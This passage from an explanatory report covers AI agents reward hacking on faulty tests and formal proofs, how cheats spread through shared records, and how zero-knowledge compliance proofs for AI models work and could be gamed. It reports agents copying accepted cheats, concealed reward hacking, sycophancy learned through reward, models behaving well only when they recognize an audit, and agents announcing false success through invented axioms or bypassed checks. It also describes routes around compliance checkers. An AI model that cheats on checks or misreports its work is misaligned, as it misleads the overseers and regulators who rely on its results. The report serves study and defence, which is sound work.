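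From the second round on, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did not always stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. A rejected cheat still shows an agent how to do it, though agents copied the identical code far more often when the record marked it as accepted.

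Cheating carried over to new problems mainly within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. Among fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second problem.

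Honest warnings sometimes worked better than rejection. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning that named the faulty test and the rule cut this to 12, and a second warning cut it to 2. But once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Models differed sharply, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only problems whose tests no program could pass without cheating, so the percentages shouldn't be read as rates for ordinary work.

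No model's weights changed in these experiments, but the shared record had some of the same effect as training because it preserved successful cheats and passed them on. If a developer later trained a model on the team's accepted work, as DeepSeek did with its provers' accepted proofs, that model would start with a higher q.

### What strict checking can do during training

The direct remedy is to lower q before the habit spreads. To keep false work below 1% of everything accepted, q must be less than p/99, so harder problems need a stricter checker. If the model solves a problem honestly 40% of the time, a q of 0.004 is enough. For a problem it solves honestly once in 10,000 attempts, q must be about one in a million. A developer who moves on to harder problems and keeps the same checker therefore gets a less reliable training signal.

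Strict checking does not have to be slow. In the hardest row of the table, a fast checker would accept about nine of 8,192 attempts, and the developer could run a stricter tool such as Comparator on only those nine before giving any reward. Easier problems produce more accepted proofs, so rechecking takes longer. Rechecking before the reward matters because an audit after training would find the false proofs only after the model had learned from them.

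Developers can also look for loopholes by setting tasks that nobody can complete honestly, like Vaid's problems with a faulty test. A prover could be given statements known to be false. Any accepted proof would then reveal a loophole, and the developer could withhold the reward and repair the checker. EleutherAI proposes to test whether easily exploited problems in an evaluation set can similarly give early warning that a model is learning to cheat.

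Stricter checking has less effect on loopholes that the checker can't recognize. A proof of a mistyped theorem is valid, so a stricter kernel will still accept it. And if a checker penalizes only the cheats it catches, training may favour cheats it doesn't catch. Vaid cites a 2026 study by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues in which penalizing only a model's final actions led to concealed reward hacking that carried over to new tasks.

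Even a checker that never accepts a wrong answer can reinforce a bad habit. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each question came with a suggestion from the user, and a fixed share of these suggestions were right. When at least half were right, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. Training had reinforced agreeing with the user because it coincided with correct answers often enough. The model had only half a billion parameters, so a more capable one might have learned the arithmetic instead.

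The same limit applies to a model that aims to please its grader. If the grader is strict and correct, such a model earns full reward for honest work, so training does not push it toward a different aim. Højmark and colleagues point out that adding more varied training problems may not help either, as long as the model keeps predicting correctly what the grader will reward. Strict checking can make the model's work genuine during training, but developers have to test separately how it behaves with a weaker checker or none at all.

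## What a cryptographic proof of compliance establishes

Testing a model's behaviour is harder for a regulator than for the developer, because companies usually keep a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) secret. A company can publish its own test results, but *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) points out that a dishonest company could make them up. Outsiders could run the tests over the internet, but many models used in sensitive work, such as screening job applicants, are not publicly accessible. With a compliance proof, the company runs the test itself and proves that it did so correctly. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

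### Commitments and proofs

The company first publishes a commitment to its model's weights, a value that fixes the weights without revealing them. It can make one with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string. Outsiders can't recover the weights from the string, and the company can't find other weights that produce the same string.

The company then proves a claim about the committed weights. Most designs use a zk-SNARK, a short proof that a program gave a certain output on a public input and a private one. Here the test questions could be the public input and the weights the private input. The proof should have three properties:

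- Completeness: if the claim is true and the company follows the procedure, the checker accepts.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, the checker accepts with only negligible probability, whatever a company with realistic computing power tries.
- Zero knowledge: the proof reveals nothing about the private input except that the claim is true.

A cheating prover's chance of success is "negligible" if it eventually falls below 1/λᵏ for every fixed k as λ, a security parameter the designer chooses, grows. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) calculate about 127 bits of security for their design, which means a cheating prover has roughly a 1 in 2¹²⁷ chance of success.

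Ordinary soundness isn't enough for a claim about committed weights. A hash is much shorter than the weights, so vast numbers of different weight files share each hash, and some of them would probably score perfectly on any given test. The claim "there are weights with this hash that pass" is therefore almost always true, even if nobody could find those weights. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) uses a stronger property called knowledge soundness. If a company can get a proof accepted, then, except with negligible probability, some procedure could extract a valid private input from the company's own computation. So the company must have weights that pass, and since it can't find two files with the same hash, they must be the weights it committed to.

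The guarantees also depend on how people set the system up. ZKTorch relies on public numbers derived from a secret, and anyone who kept the secret could forge proofs. Another system, ZkAudit, can take its numbers from a public ceremony with more than 75 participants. The ceremony is secure if even one participant was honest, according to *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica, Kang and colleagues, 2024). ZkAudit can also use a different kind of commitment that needs no such secret.

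### Turning a model into equations

A proof system works with whole numbers modulo a large prime, keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime, and it can check only a few kinds of conditions, so it can't check a neural network directly. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues put every number in the computation, including the intermediate results, in a grid. They can require two cells to be equal, the cells in a row to satisfy a polynomial equation, or some cells to match an entry in a fixed table.

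Neural networks use decimals, so the company first multiplies each one by a scale factor and rounds it. With a scale factor of 1,000, a weight of 0.314 becomes 314 and an input of 0.25 becomes 250. Their product is 78,500, and the system must divide by 1,000 to get back to the original scale. It has no ordinary division, so the company supplies the quotient b and the remainder r, and the proof shows that

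a = b · c + r, with 0 ≤ r < c.

Here a = 78,500, c = 1,000, b = 78 and r = 500. The range condition is needed because b = 77 and r = 1,500 also satisfy the equation.

Always rounding down loses precision. When Waiwitlikhit and colleagues rounded to the nearest whole number instead, the accuracy of one small image classifier rose from 59.1% to 70.4%.

Other steps need other conditions. A number c is the larger of a and b if (c − a)(c − b) = 0 and neither c − a nor c − b is negative. For functions with no simple equation, such as the exponential, the system uses a table of inputs and outputs, and the proof shows that every input-output pair used in the computation appears in the table. South and colleagues needed about 9.4 million conditions to prove the computation of one token (a word or part of a word) by a language model with only 250,000 parameters.

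A short proof can cover millions of conditions because of a fact about polynomials. In ZKTorch, a list of n values becomes a polynomial that takes those values at n fixed points, the solutions of xⁿ = 1. For some of its checks, the system combines such polynomials into another one, R(x), which is zero at all n points if the condition holds everywhere in the list. This happens exactly when

R(x) = Q(x) · (xⁿ − 1)

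for some polynomial Q. The company commits to its polynomials and to Q. It then reveals their values at one random point, with evidence that the values match the commitments, and the checker tests the equation at that point alone.

If the condition fails anywhere in the list, the two sides are different polynomials, and two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points. ZKTorch picks the point from about 2²⁵⁴ possibilities, so even if d is a billion, a false equation passes with probability below 1 in 2²²⁰. The company must not know the point before it commits, or it could choose values that make the two sides equal there. The system usually computes the point by hashing the commitments, so that no regulator has to be online to pick it.

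### A worked claim: 950 correct answers out of 1,000

Suppose a company wants to prove that "the model with these committed weights answers at least 950 of these 1,000 committed test items correctly."

The regulator writes 1,000 multiple-choice questions with an answer key and publishes a commitment to them. The company publishes a commitment to its weights. The regulator sends the company the questions only after both commitments are published. Liang and colleagues also fix the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the company can't tune the model to them. The regulator's commitment prevents it from swapping in different questions later.

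The company runs the model on every question. For question i, let aᵢ be the model's answer, kᵢ the answer in the key and sᵢ the mark. The proof shows that:

- the weights, questions and key match the two commitments;
- each aᵢ is the option that scores highest when the model runs with those weights;
- sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) = 0, so every mark is 0 or 1;
- sᵢ(aᵢ − kᵢ) = 0, so a wrong answer can't get a mark of 1;
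- the sum of the marks minus 950 lies between 0 and 50.

The company could give a correct answer a mark of 0, but this would only lower its total.

The proof doesn't reveal which questions the model got wrong. South and colleagues also describe a simpler version, in which each question has a separate proof and the model's answers are public. This version avoids the work of combining the proofs and lets outsiders look for other problems, such as worse results for some groups of people. But competitors could use the published answers to train a copy of the model.

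### What the claim leaves open

| Question | Does the proof settle it? |
|---|---|
| Does the company have weights that match the commitment? | Yes |
| Do at least 950 of the model's answers, in rounded arithmetic, match the key? | Yes |
| Is the key right? | No |
| Had the company seen the questions before it committed? | No; the regulator has to keep them secret |
| Do the questions represent real use? | No |
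| Do customers get this model? | Only with further proofs |
| Does a score of 95% serve the law's purpose? | No |

If the regulator drew the questions at random from real use, we can calculate how far the score carries over to real use. For n random questions, the chance that the measured rate is off by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). With 1,000 questions, the true rate is within about 4 percentage points of the measured one with 90% confidence. But the proof covers only the marking, not the choice of questions. A model could pass on English exam questions and do badly on medical questions in Polish.

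A company could also pass the test with one model and serve customers another. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) notes that a provider could secretly switch to a smaller model to save money. South and colleagues suggest that customers challenge the company to prove that an answer it has already given came from the committed weights. If 5% of answers come from a cheaper model, 60 random challenges have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The company can produce the proof after it answers, so customers don't have to wait for it. The check has to allow for rounding and for any randomness in the model's answers. It covers only the weights, so the claim also has to include any instructions or filters the company adds around the model.

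The proof uses a rounded copy of the model. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, found that rounding barely changed how well a 13-billion-parameter model predicted text. Its score, where lower is better, went from 6.520 to 6.528. A difference that small rarely matters, although it could change a few close answers for a model that scores exactly 950.

A rule can fail to capture the law's purpose, just as a formal statement can fail to capture what its author meant. For example, a law against dangerous medical advice is about what patients read and do, which a multiple-choice exam measures only indirectly. South and colleagues write that such a proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

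### Proofs of inference

Inference means running a trained model, and a proof of inference shows that committed weights produced a particular output. The worked claim needs a thousand of these proofs, or one large proof that covers all thousand outputs.

| System | Model | Input | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ezkl, in South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | one token | 2,781 s | 2.7 s |
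| zkLLM, by Sun and colleagues | Llama 2, 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 803 s | 4.0 s |
| ZKTorch, by Chen and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion | one token | 2,646 s | 100 s |

The times aren't directly comparable. zkLLM is built for language models and ran on a graphics chip, while ZKTorch ran on ordinary processors and handles 61 kinds of operation, enough for image and speech models too. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) lists another general system, zkPyTorch, at 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

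At zkLLM's speed, proving the worked claim for a 13-billion-parameter model would take about nine days on one chip if each question needs its own proof. With ezkl, it would take 32 days for a model some 50,000 times smaller. The proofs can run in parallel, so a company with many machines could finish much sooner. This may be acceptable for an annual audit, but proving every answer to every customer would be much harder because a proof takes far more computation than the answer. *zkComposer* (2026) measured zkGPT on a 192-core machine, where generating a response took 94.55 milliseconds and proving 64 tokens took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long.

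### Audits of hidden models

ZkAudit's proofs can cover a model's training data as well as its test score. The company commits to its data and proves that it trained the weights on that data, in an order set by public random numbers. An auditor can then ask the company to compute any function of the data and weights, and the company returns the result with a proof. An audit of the data is worthwhile only because the data is linked to the weights. Without that link, a company could commit to a harmless dataset that it had never used.

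In one audit, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues checked whether any of the 1,020 training images in a flower collection resembled a copyright holder's picture. They estimated the cost at $108, or about 10 cents per image. Even with a correct proof, the copyright holder still has to accept the program's measure of resemblance. Another audit estimated how highly a film recommender ranked a given item, to check whether the company was suppressing it. It cost $0.42 for an estimate within 5 percentage points and $10.59 for one within 1 point. The most expensive audit, at $8,456, tested how recommendations would change under different training, which required proving the training twice.

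Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare that last figure with the $13 million average cost of auditing a large American company's accounts. The comparison favors ZkAudit because the recommender was small and simple. For one of their image classifiers, proving a single training step on one image took up to 328 seconds. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture and does not protect against harmful examples planted in the training data.

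Liang and colleagues can handle much larger models because they don't prove training. Their proof covers one run of the committed model on texts the auditor chooses, and it certifies a score, such as how well the model predicts those texts. The auditor can also request the difference between two groups' scores, as a fairness check, or the score on one suspicious text, which may indicate that the model memorized it. They report a proving time of 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens. They added up the times of separate operations, using artificial inputs and some interpolation, so a complete proof may take longer. The proof doesn't cover how the company obtained the weights, so a stolen model with the same score would pass, even though the "PoT" in the name zkLLMPoT stands for "proof of training".

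### Fairness proofs

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) combines zero-knowledge proofs with a method for certifying the fairness of fully connected networks, one of the simplest types of neural network. The public can verify the result while the company keeps the model confidential.

*FairZK* (2025) derives a bound on a model's unfairness from its weights and summary information about the inputs, then proves that the company calculated the bound correctly. The proof took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters, much less than proving individual decisions would take. The method doesn't run the model on test cases, so an unrepresentative test set can't distort the result. But a regulator has to trust the summary information and decide whether this measure of unfairness matches what the law forbids.

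### Claims about training

Some rules concern how a company made a model, such as which data it used. The model's score can't show whether the company followed these rules, because two very different training runs can produce models with the same score.

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposes a detailed training log. The company saves the model's weights at intervals and records the data and settings used in between. A verifier, such as a regulator, can then repeat some of the training steps and check whether they lead from one saved version to the next. This needs no elaborate cryptography, but the verifier sees the weights and data, so it doesn't suit a company that wants to keep them secret from the regulator.

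*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses the data more directly. In one method, the company commits to the random seed for training in advance. Another method relies on a model temporarily doing unusually well on examples it has just trained on. If the log lists an example but the model shows no such improvement, the entry is suspicious. These checks caught every known attack from proof-of-learning research. This is useful evidence, but weaker than cryptographic soundness, which also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet.

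Cryptographic proofs of training exist only for small models. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per update for a network with 10 million parameters. Liang and colleagues report that Kaizen, another system, needs 882 seconds per update for a network of about the same size. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that both systems leave out softmax, a standard step that turns a model's scores into probabilities. At Kaizen's speed, proving a run of 100,000 updates would take almost three years, and the model would be less than a thousandth the size of the largest one zkLLM handled. Sun and colleagues expect that proving the training of large language models may remain impractical.

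### Secure hardware and present use

Secure hardware is a cheaper alternative. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an encrypted area that the computer's owner can't read or alter, and sign a statement of what ran there. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) load the model and the test into an enclave and publish the signed result. Later answers can carry a signature that links them to the audited model. In their prototype, 100,000 tokens from a compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama model cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip. They expect enclaves on graphics chips to reduce the cost to perhaps five times the normal amount. But anyone who relies on the signature has to trust the hardware's maker (Amazon, in the prototype), and researchers have broken such protections before. Running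 the audit on several makers' hardware makes a false result less likely, but it also adds places where the weights could leak. The signature covers only what ran, so it doesn't resolve the questions about test items and the purpose of the rule.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) also recommends both approaches: full zero-knowledge audits for occasional checks where nobody wants to trust the hardware manufacturer, and secure hardware where people are willing to. For a constant stream of answers, it recommends proving only a sample of them.

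Companies have not yet widely adopted these proofs. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four AI vendors and found that none offered proofs of inference as a product. It rates the technique as still needing research and development because proofs for the largest models take so much computation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) calls the amount of computation prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters.

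As of December 2026, there seems to be no public case of a regulator relying on a cryptographic proof of compliance. LexTech Institute's *Le zkML au service de la conformité réglementaire des systèmes d'IA* suggests that rules such as the EU's AI Act may come to include such proofs. Courts and regulators would first need standards for deciding which proofs count as valid evidence.

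## Where optimization would press on a cryptographic compliance checker

Since no regulator seems to rely on compliance proofs yet, companies have had little reason to game one. As of December 2026, there also seems to be no public case of an AI agent doing so. What would happen if these proofs came into use is therefore an inference from neighbouring cases. It rests on these premises:

1. Companies, or the agents that work for them, gain something when a compliance checker accepts a proof.
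2. Optimization tends to find the cheapest way to get accepted.
3. Breaking the cryptography itself is rarely the cheapest way.

If all of them hold, optimization would press on the parts around the cryptography, such as the wording of the rule, the test questions, the equations that encode the rule, and the software that checks the proof.

### Who gains from an accepted proof

A company has a reason to seek a certificate if its model can't be used to screen job applicants without one. A developer could also use the checker's verdict as a training reward, or tell an agent to get the model certified and judge the agent by whether the model receives a certificate.

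All of this is hypothetical for now, but blockchains offer some real experience because an accepted proof there can release money. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) reports that deployments of a single proof system secure more than $5.5 billion. Given the amount at stake, there has been surprisingly little theft. *SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security flaws in such systems, found no publicly disclosed malicious attack. zkSecurity, which audits zero-knowledge systems, dates the first one to February 2026, when someone drained about $5,000 from a service called Veil.

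The true number may be higher, since a forged proof looks just like a valid one. Still, the record counts against the idea that any large reward soon leads to an exploit.

### Whether optimization finds the cheap route

The closest public example to the missing case comes from agents that verify cryptographic software. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, whose agent writes specifications and proofs for existing code. An early version reported finishing 97.1% of the curve25519-dalek library. An audit then found that 11 of its proofs relied on invented axioms and another five broke other parts of the library. The rules against cheating were in the agent's prompt, and no program enforced them.

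*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports a similar incident, in which an agent writing verified security software bypassed a weak check and announced success. Other defects in that project look more like honest mistakes. An agent can only achieve what it gets feedback on, so one encoder passed the proofs even though it was correct for only one choice of parameters.

Training can also move a model away from shortcuts. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), an audit checked submissions for constructs that tell a program verifier to accept something without proof. Submissions that used them scored lower than submitting nothing. By the end of training, audit failures were close to zero on two tasks and at 0.4% of submissions on another. But the audit can only reject constructs on its list, so the result doesn't show what the model would do with an unlisted loophole.

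The premise is somewhat too strong. EleutherAI's models barely learned to use loopholes they rarely tried, so training finds the easiest route among those a model attempts. A company's engineers don't have this limitation, because they can think of a route and use it deliberately. Honest compliance may also be the easiest route. A company whose model answers 98% of the questions correctly has no reason to look for another way to pass a test that requires 95%.

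### Why guessing is hopeless

Suppose that a false claim has a probability of at most 2⁻¹²⁸ of being accepted on each attempt. The chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is then at most N × 2⁻¹²⁸. For 2⁶⁰ attempts, this gives

2⁶⁰ × 2⁻¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁶⁸,

or about 1 in 3 × 10²⁰. At a billion attempts per second, 2⁶⁰ attempts would take more than 36 years.

In most designs, a company computes the random point by hashing its own commitments, so it can change a commitment and try again without contacting the regulator. The bound covers these private attempts too, provided that the error for each attempt is 2⁻¹²⁸.

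Training doesn't help a model forge proofs either. A test suite may give a program more credit for passing 900 tests than for passing 800, which lets a model improve gradually. A cryptographic checker gives no credit for a nearly correct proof. If every false proof gets a reward of 0, training can't favor the attempts that came closer.

This makes the cryptographic core a far stricter checker than any in the earlier cases. If each attempt has a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of being falsely accepted, the chance of any false acceptance among the 8,192 verdicts in one iteration of DeepSeek's training would be at most 2⁻¹¹⁵.

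### Choosing the model that got lucky

A company can look for a true but misleading claim instead of trying to get the checker to accept a false one. In the worked example, the claim is that a committed model answers at least 950 of 1,000 test questions correctly. Suppose the company has 200 candidate models, and each would answer 94% of all such questions correctly, which is below the 95% that the certificate is meant to represent.

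On 1,000 random questions, a candidate gets 940 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.94 × 0.06), or about 7.5. It will score 950 or more by chance about one time in ten. If the candidates' results are independent, about 20 of the 200 will pass.

The company can now commit to one of those 20 and prove its score. The proof is valid, the claim is true, and soundness is intact. The company has to generate only one proof, however many candidates it tests, so the heavy computation that proving requires doesn't discourage it from searching. With only seven candidates, the odds that at least one passes are better than even.

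Real candidates would not be independent. Versions saved from one training run make many of the same mistakes, so nearly all of them might pass some tests and none might pass others, although the average would still be 20. They would also differ in quality. Choosing by score therefore tends to pick better models as well as luckier ones, which is why developers do it, but the winner's score still overstates how good it is.

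The regulator can guard against this by drawing fresh questions after the company has chosen a model. A lucky model's true accuracy is still 94%, so it has only a one-in-ten chance of passing again, and about 18 of the 20 lucky models would fail. The worked example has this protection because the regulator sends the questions only after the company publishes its commitment. The protection disappears if the regulator reuses last year's questions or if the test is a public benchmark. It also weakens if a company can fail and quietly apply again with another model, so the regulator should record every attempt.

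Raising the pass mark works less well. At 965, the chance that any of the 200 candidates passes falls to about 5%. But a company that honestly submits a single model with a true accuracy of 96% would then fail about three times in four.

Fresh questions also can't help if they are a poor test of what the law is meant to ensure. A developer that trains on the verdict will favour whatever raises scores on questions of that kind, which may include recognizing them. If a model answers carefully only when a question looks like part of an audit, the proof will correctly certify its careful answers. A regulator can make audit questions harder to recognize by sampling them from real use.

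### Flaws in the equations and the software

Chaliasos and colleagues collected 141 security flaws in systems that use zk-SNARKs, reported between 2018 and 2024. They sorted them by layer:

| Layer | Its job | Flaws | Flaws that break soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | State the claim as equations | 99 | 94 |
| Frontend | Translate the developer's code into a form the proof system can use | 6 | 2 |
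| Backend | Create and check the proofs | 23 | 17 |
| Integration | Supply the inputs and act on the verdict | 13 | 11 |

Of the 99 circuit flaws, 95 were missing or insufficient conditions. In the worked example, the condition sᵢ(aᵢ − kᵢ) = 0 stops a wrong answer from getting a mark of 1. If the designers forgot it, the company could give itself full marks and the checker would accept the proof. The most common cause, with 34 cases, was a mistake in translating ordinary program logic into equations. This is the same kind of problem as a formal statement that differs from what its author meant, and in both cases the checker works correctly.

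These counts show where people have found flaws, which may not be where most flaws are. Security audits supplied 86 of the 99 circuit flaws but none of the frontend flaws, perhaps because auditors mostly read circuits. Many reports also lacked a working exploit. The data come largely from blockchain projects, so they are a better guide to the types of mistake to expect in a compliance system than to how often each would occur.

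Developers can avoid writing new equations for each claim by using a zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, which proves that an ordinary program ran correctly. The equations then describe the machine's instructions and are shared across applications, so there are fewer places to make a mistake, but each mistake can affect many applications.

Wen and colleagues gathered 37 known flaws in six zkVMs. In 28 of them, the equations accepted a run that the machine's rules forbid. They then built BEAK, a testing program that uses reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching new combinations of awkward cases. It found 25 of the 37 known flaws and 14 new ones, which the developers have since fixed. Earlier tools also found such flaws. *Arguzz* (2025) reports 11, including three that affected soundness, in three zkVMs. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports 13, including seven that affected soundness,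 in four sets of tools for writing circuits.

BEAK was a deliberate bug hunt rather than a case of gaming, but it shows that optimization can find flaws in the equations. When Wen and colleagues removed the parts that steered BEAK towards awkward cases, it found none of the 28 soundness flaws. An honest run doesn't reveal these flaws, because the program still gives the right output. To exploit one, somebody has to change the intermediate values that go into the proof. A model that only answers test questions therefore could not find one in the same way that DeepSeek's small prover found its loophole while writing fairly ordinary proofs.

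A compiler error can also change the rule without anyone noticing. The compiled program can behave differently from its source code, and a proof about the compiled program can still be valid. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) studies this risk for zkVMs. It lists 124 errors of this general kind that developers fixed in just one widely used compiler, LLVM, in a little over two years. Only some of them would affect any particular compliance program, but a regulator who read that program's source code would probably not notice those that did.

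Of the 23 flaws in the backend, 16 were in the verifier, the software that decides whether to accept a proof. Rekt News' *Default Settings* reports that six proof systems shared a flaw that let a prover choose a value after seeing the random challenge, and that each fix took only a line or two of code. *Finding a vulnerability in Starknet’s zero-knowledge proof system with our AI auditor* (Sun, 2026) describes a soundness flaw in the system that protects a blockchain with $400 million in user assets. The cause was even simpler in the first two known exploits of live zero-knowledge systems, where, according to zkSecurity, the developers had left out the last step of setting up the verifier. An attacker could exploit any of these flaws without beating odds of 1 in 2¹²⁸.

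The inputs also need checking. Of the 13 integration flaws, ten came from failing to validate input data. A compliance checker has to confirm that the commitment in the proof is the one the company published for the model it sells, and that the questions are the regulator's. Otherwise, a company could submit a valid proof about some other model. Comparator prevents the equivalent substitution in Lean. Chaliasos and colleagues found no specialized tools for detecting flaws in this layer, and only five of the 75 relevant audit reports mentioned any specialized tools.

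### HAWK and the mathematics underneath

The guessing bound also assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, and AI has begun to test such beliefs. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who was not an expert in this type of cryptography, found and verified the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

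The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. For the smallest version, it reduced the expected work to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, takes the withdrawal as a sign that the evaluation process worked.

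HAWK is a signature scheme rather than a proof system, and nobody had deployed it, so the result doesn't weaken any of the compliance proofs described here. But it does indicate what this kind of research costs, and a company could easily lose more than $100,000 by failing an audit. If a comparable discovery cut a proof system's security from 128 bits to 64, the bound on the chance of success in 2⁶⁰ attempts would rise from 2⁻⁶⁸ to 2⁻⁴, or 1 in 16. The premise that the core is rarely the cheapest target is therefore a judgement about current costs, which AI may change.

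So far, the results closest to compliance proofs are much more modest. Anthropic also improved attacks on Poseidon, a hash function designed for zero-knowledge proofs, but by less than a factor of ten, or fewer than four bits. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reviewed AI's progress in breaking cryptography and concluded that there was some, "but not yet where it matters most". That was in October, and the field is moving quickly. The Hacker News (2026) reports that on CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks released in July, each of five models broke between six and twelve full-strength schemes in the harder tier.

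When AI breaks a published cryptographic design, the hard problem underneath it often remains unsolved. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) used agents to look for weaknesses in published constructions and found eight that failed. Each flaw was in the layer built directly on the construction's underlying assumption, not in the assumption itself. For example, a design might reveal a relationship it was supposed to hide, or a security estimate might use a different probability distribution from the one claimed. This supports the premise that attackers do better by bypassing the hard problem than by trying to solve it, although the targets were selected in a way that can't show how common such failures are.

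### What cryptographers already assume

Soundness already allows for a hostile prover who knows the whole system, so cryptographers could object that an AI system trained to cheat is nothing new to them. The objection is fair about the cryptographic core, and designing for a hostile prover is an advantage over test suites, whose authors often had an honest programmer in mind.

But the guarantee applies to the mathematical design, and people still have to turn it into equations and code. Of the 141 flaws in the survey, 124 broke soundness in practice. Soundness also protects only against proofs of false claims. The company with 200 candidates proves a true claim, so even perfect cryptography would accept its proof.

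Another objection is that the model being audited may have no control over the proof. In that case, the model answers the questions and separate software proves that the computation was correct, so the model can't alter intermediate values or skip a setup step. If the developer trains the model on the verdict, that training can change only its answers. For models under audit, the argument therefore applies mainly to the rule and the test questions, which are by far the most exposed parts of the checker.

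The argument still applies in full to companies, and to agents that a company puts in charge of its compliance work. Somebody has to choose the encoding, prepare the inputs and run the proving software, and agents already do much of this kind of programming. Some blockchains reduce the risk by letting only authorized parties submit proofs. A regulator can't easily copy this, because the company wants to keep its weights secret and so has to run the prover itself. The party with the most to gain therefore usually controls the proof.

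The regulator can still have an independent group, rather than the company, write the equations and the verifier, and publish both, since neither reveals the weights. It can also require proofs from two different proof systems and accept the claim only if both pass. Chaliasos and colleagues describe this arrangement for blockchains, where a disagreement may halt the whole system. A few days' delay would matter much less for an annual audit. But a second proof system would not help if both used the same faulty encoding, and neither would detect that the company had picked a lucky model.

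### Whether AI helps the defenders more

The AI systems that find these flaws can also help people fix them before a checker goes into use. *Chai* (2026) describes agents that compared how 47 software libraries handle the same security protocols and produced more than 100 findings from the differences. One was a critical flaw in wolfSSL, which billions of devices use. The library's maintainers fixed the flaw within hours. The paper argues that this shifts the economics of auditing towards defenders, because one search covers many libraries at once.

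*Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes a more focused effort by the security company Trail of Bits. Over six months, its agents built analysis tools and a Lean model for a zkVM called Miden. The tools found an unchecked input that would have let a malicious prover forge signatures, and the Lean work produced 95 machine-checked proofs about Miden's core library. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes agents that wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptography of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions.

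AI can also review the mathematical arguments that a scheme is secure. zkSecurity's *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers* describes how Google's Gemini found an error in a celebrated paper on succinct proofs. The researchers could not fix the error and withdrew the paper's main claim. Gemini's output also included less relevant complaints, and there is no published rate of false alarms.

Checking such reviews is difficult. A crash can confirm an AI system's claim to have found an ordinary software bug, but there is no such signal for a flaw in a security argument. Anthropic had this problem with a second result, an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the standard encryption method. Claude found the attack in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

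*Can AI Agents Find Flaws in Cryptographic Proofs?* (Mai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces A0, a system meant to deal with this. The proofs A0 audits are written security arguments, not compliance proofs. A0's reward comes from three documents: a guide to searching for flaws, a list of known flaws for each case, and a guide to awarding credit. When a finding doesn't fit them, experts decide the case and revise the documents.

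A0 is itself an AI system trained with rewards from an imperfect checker, so it could learn to produce findings that match the grading guide without being right. The experts' revisions are the main protection against this. The approach seems sensible, but it uses expert time, which Anthropic's experience suggests is already the scarce resource.

It is too early to say whether attackers or defenders gain more. The published findings come mostly from people who report flaws so that developers can fix them, and a company that found a way to forge its own certificate would have good reason to keep it secret. Defenders have one advantage in compliance because they can inspect a public verifier for months before anyone depends on it, but an attacker needs only one flaw that they missed.

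Agents can also build the checkers, but their own success reports are weak evidence that a checker is sound. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes agents that built formally verified checkers for the results of other programs. The formal definitions behind one part of the system failed four of six independent reviews, although the system's own validator had reported complete success every time. In the last failed review, the reviewers got a false result past every check in the chain. The developers fixed the fault and kept the false result as a permanent test case that the system must reject.
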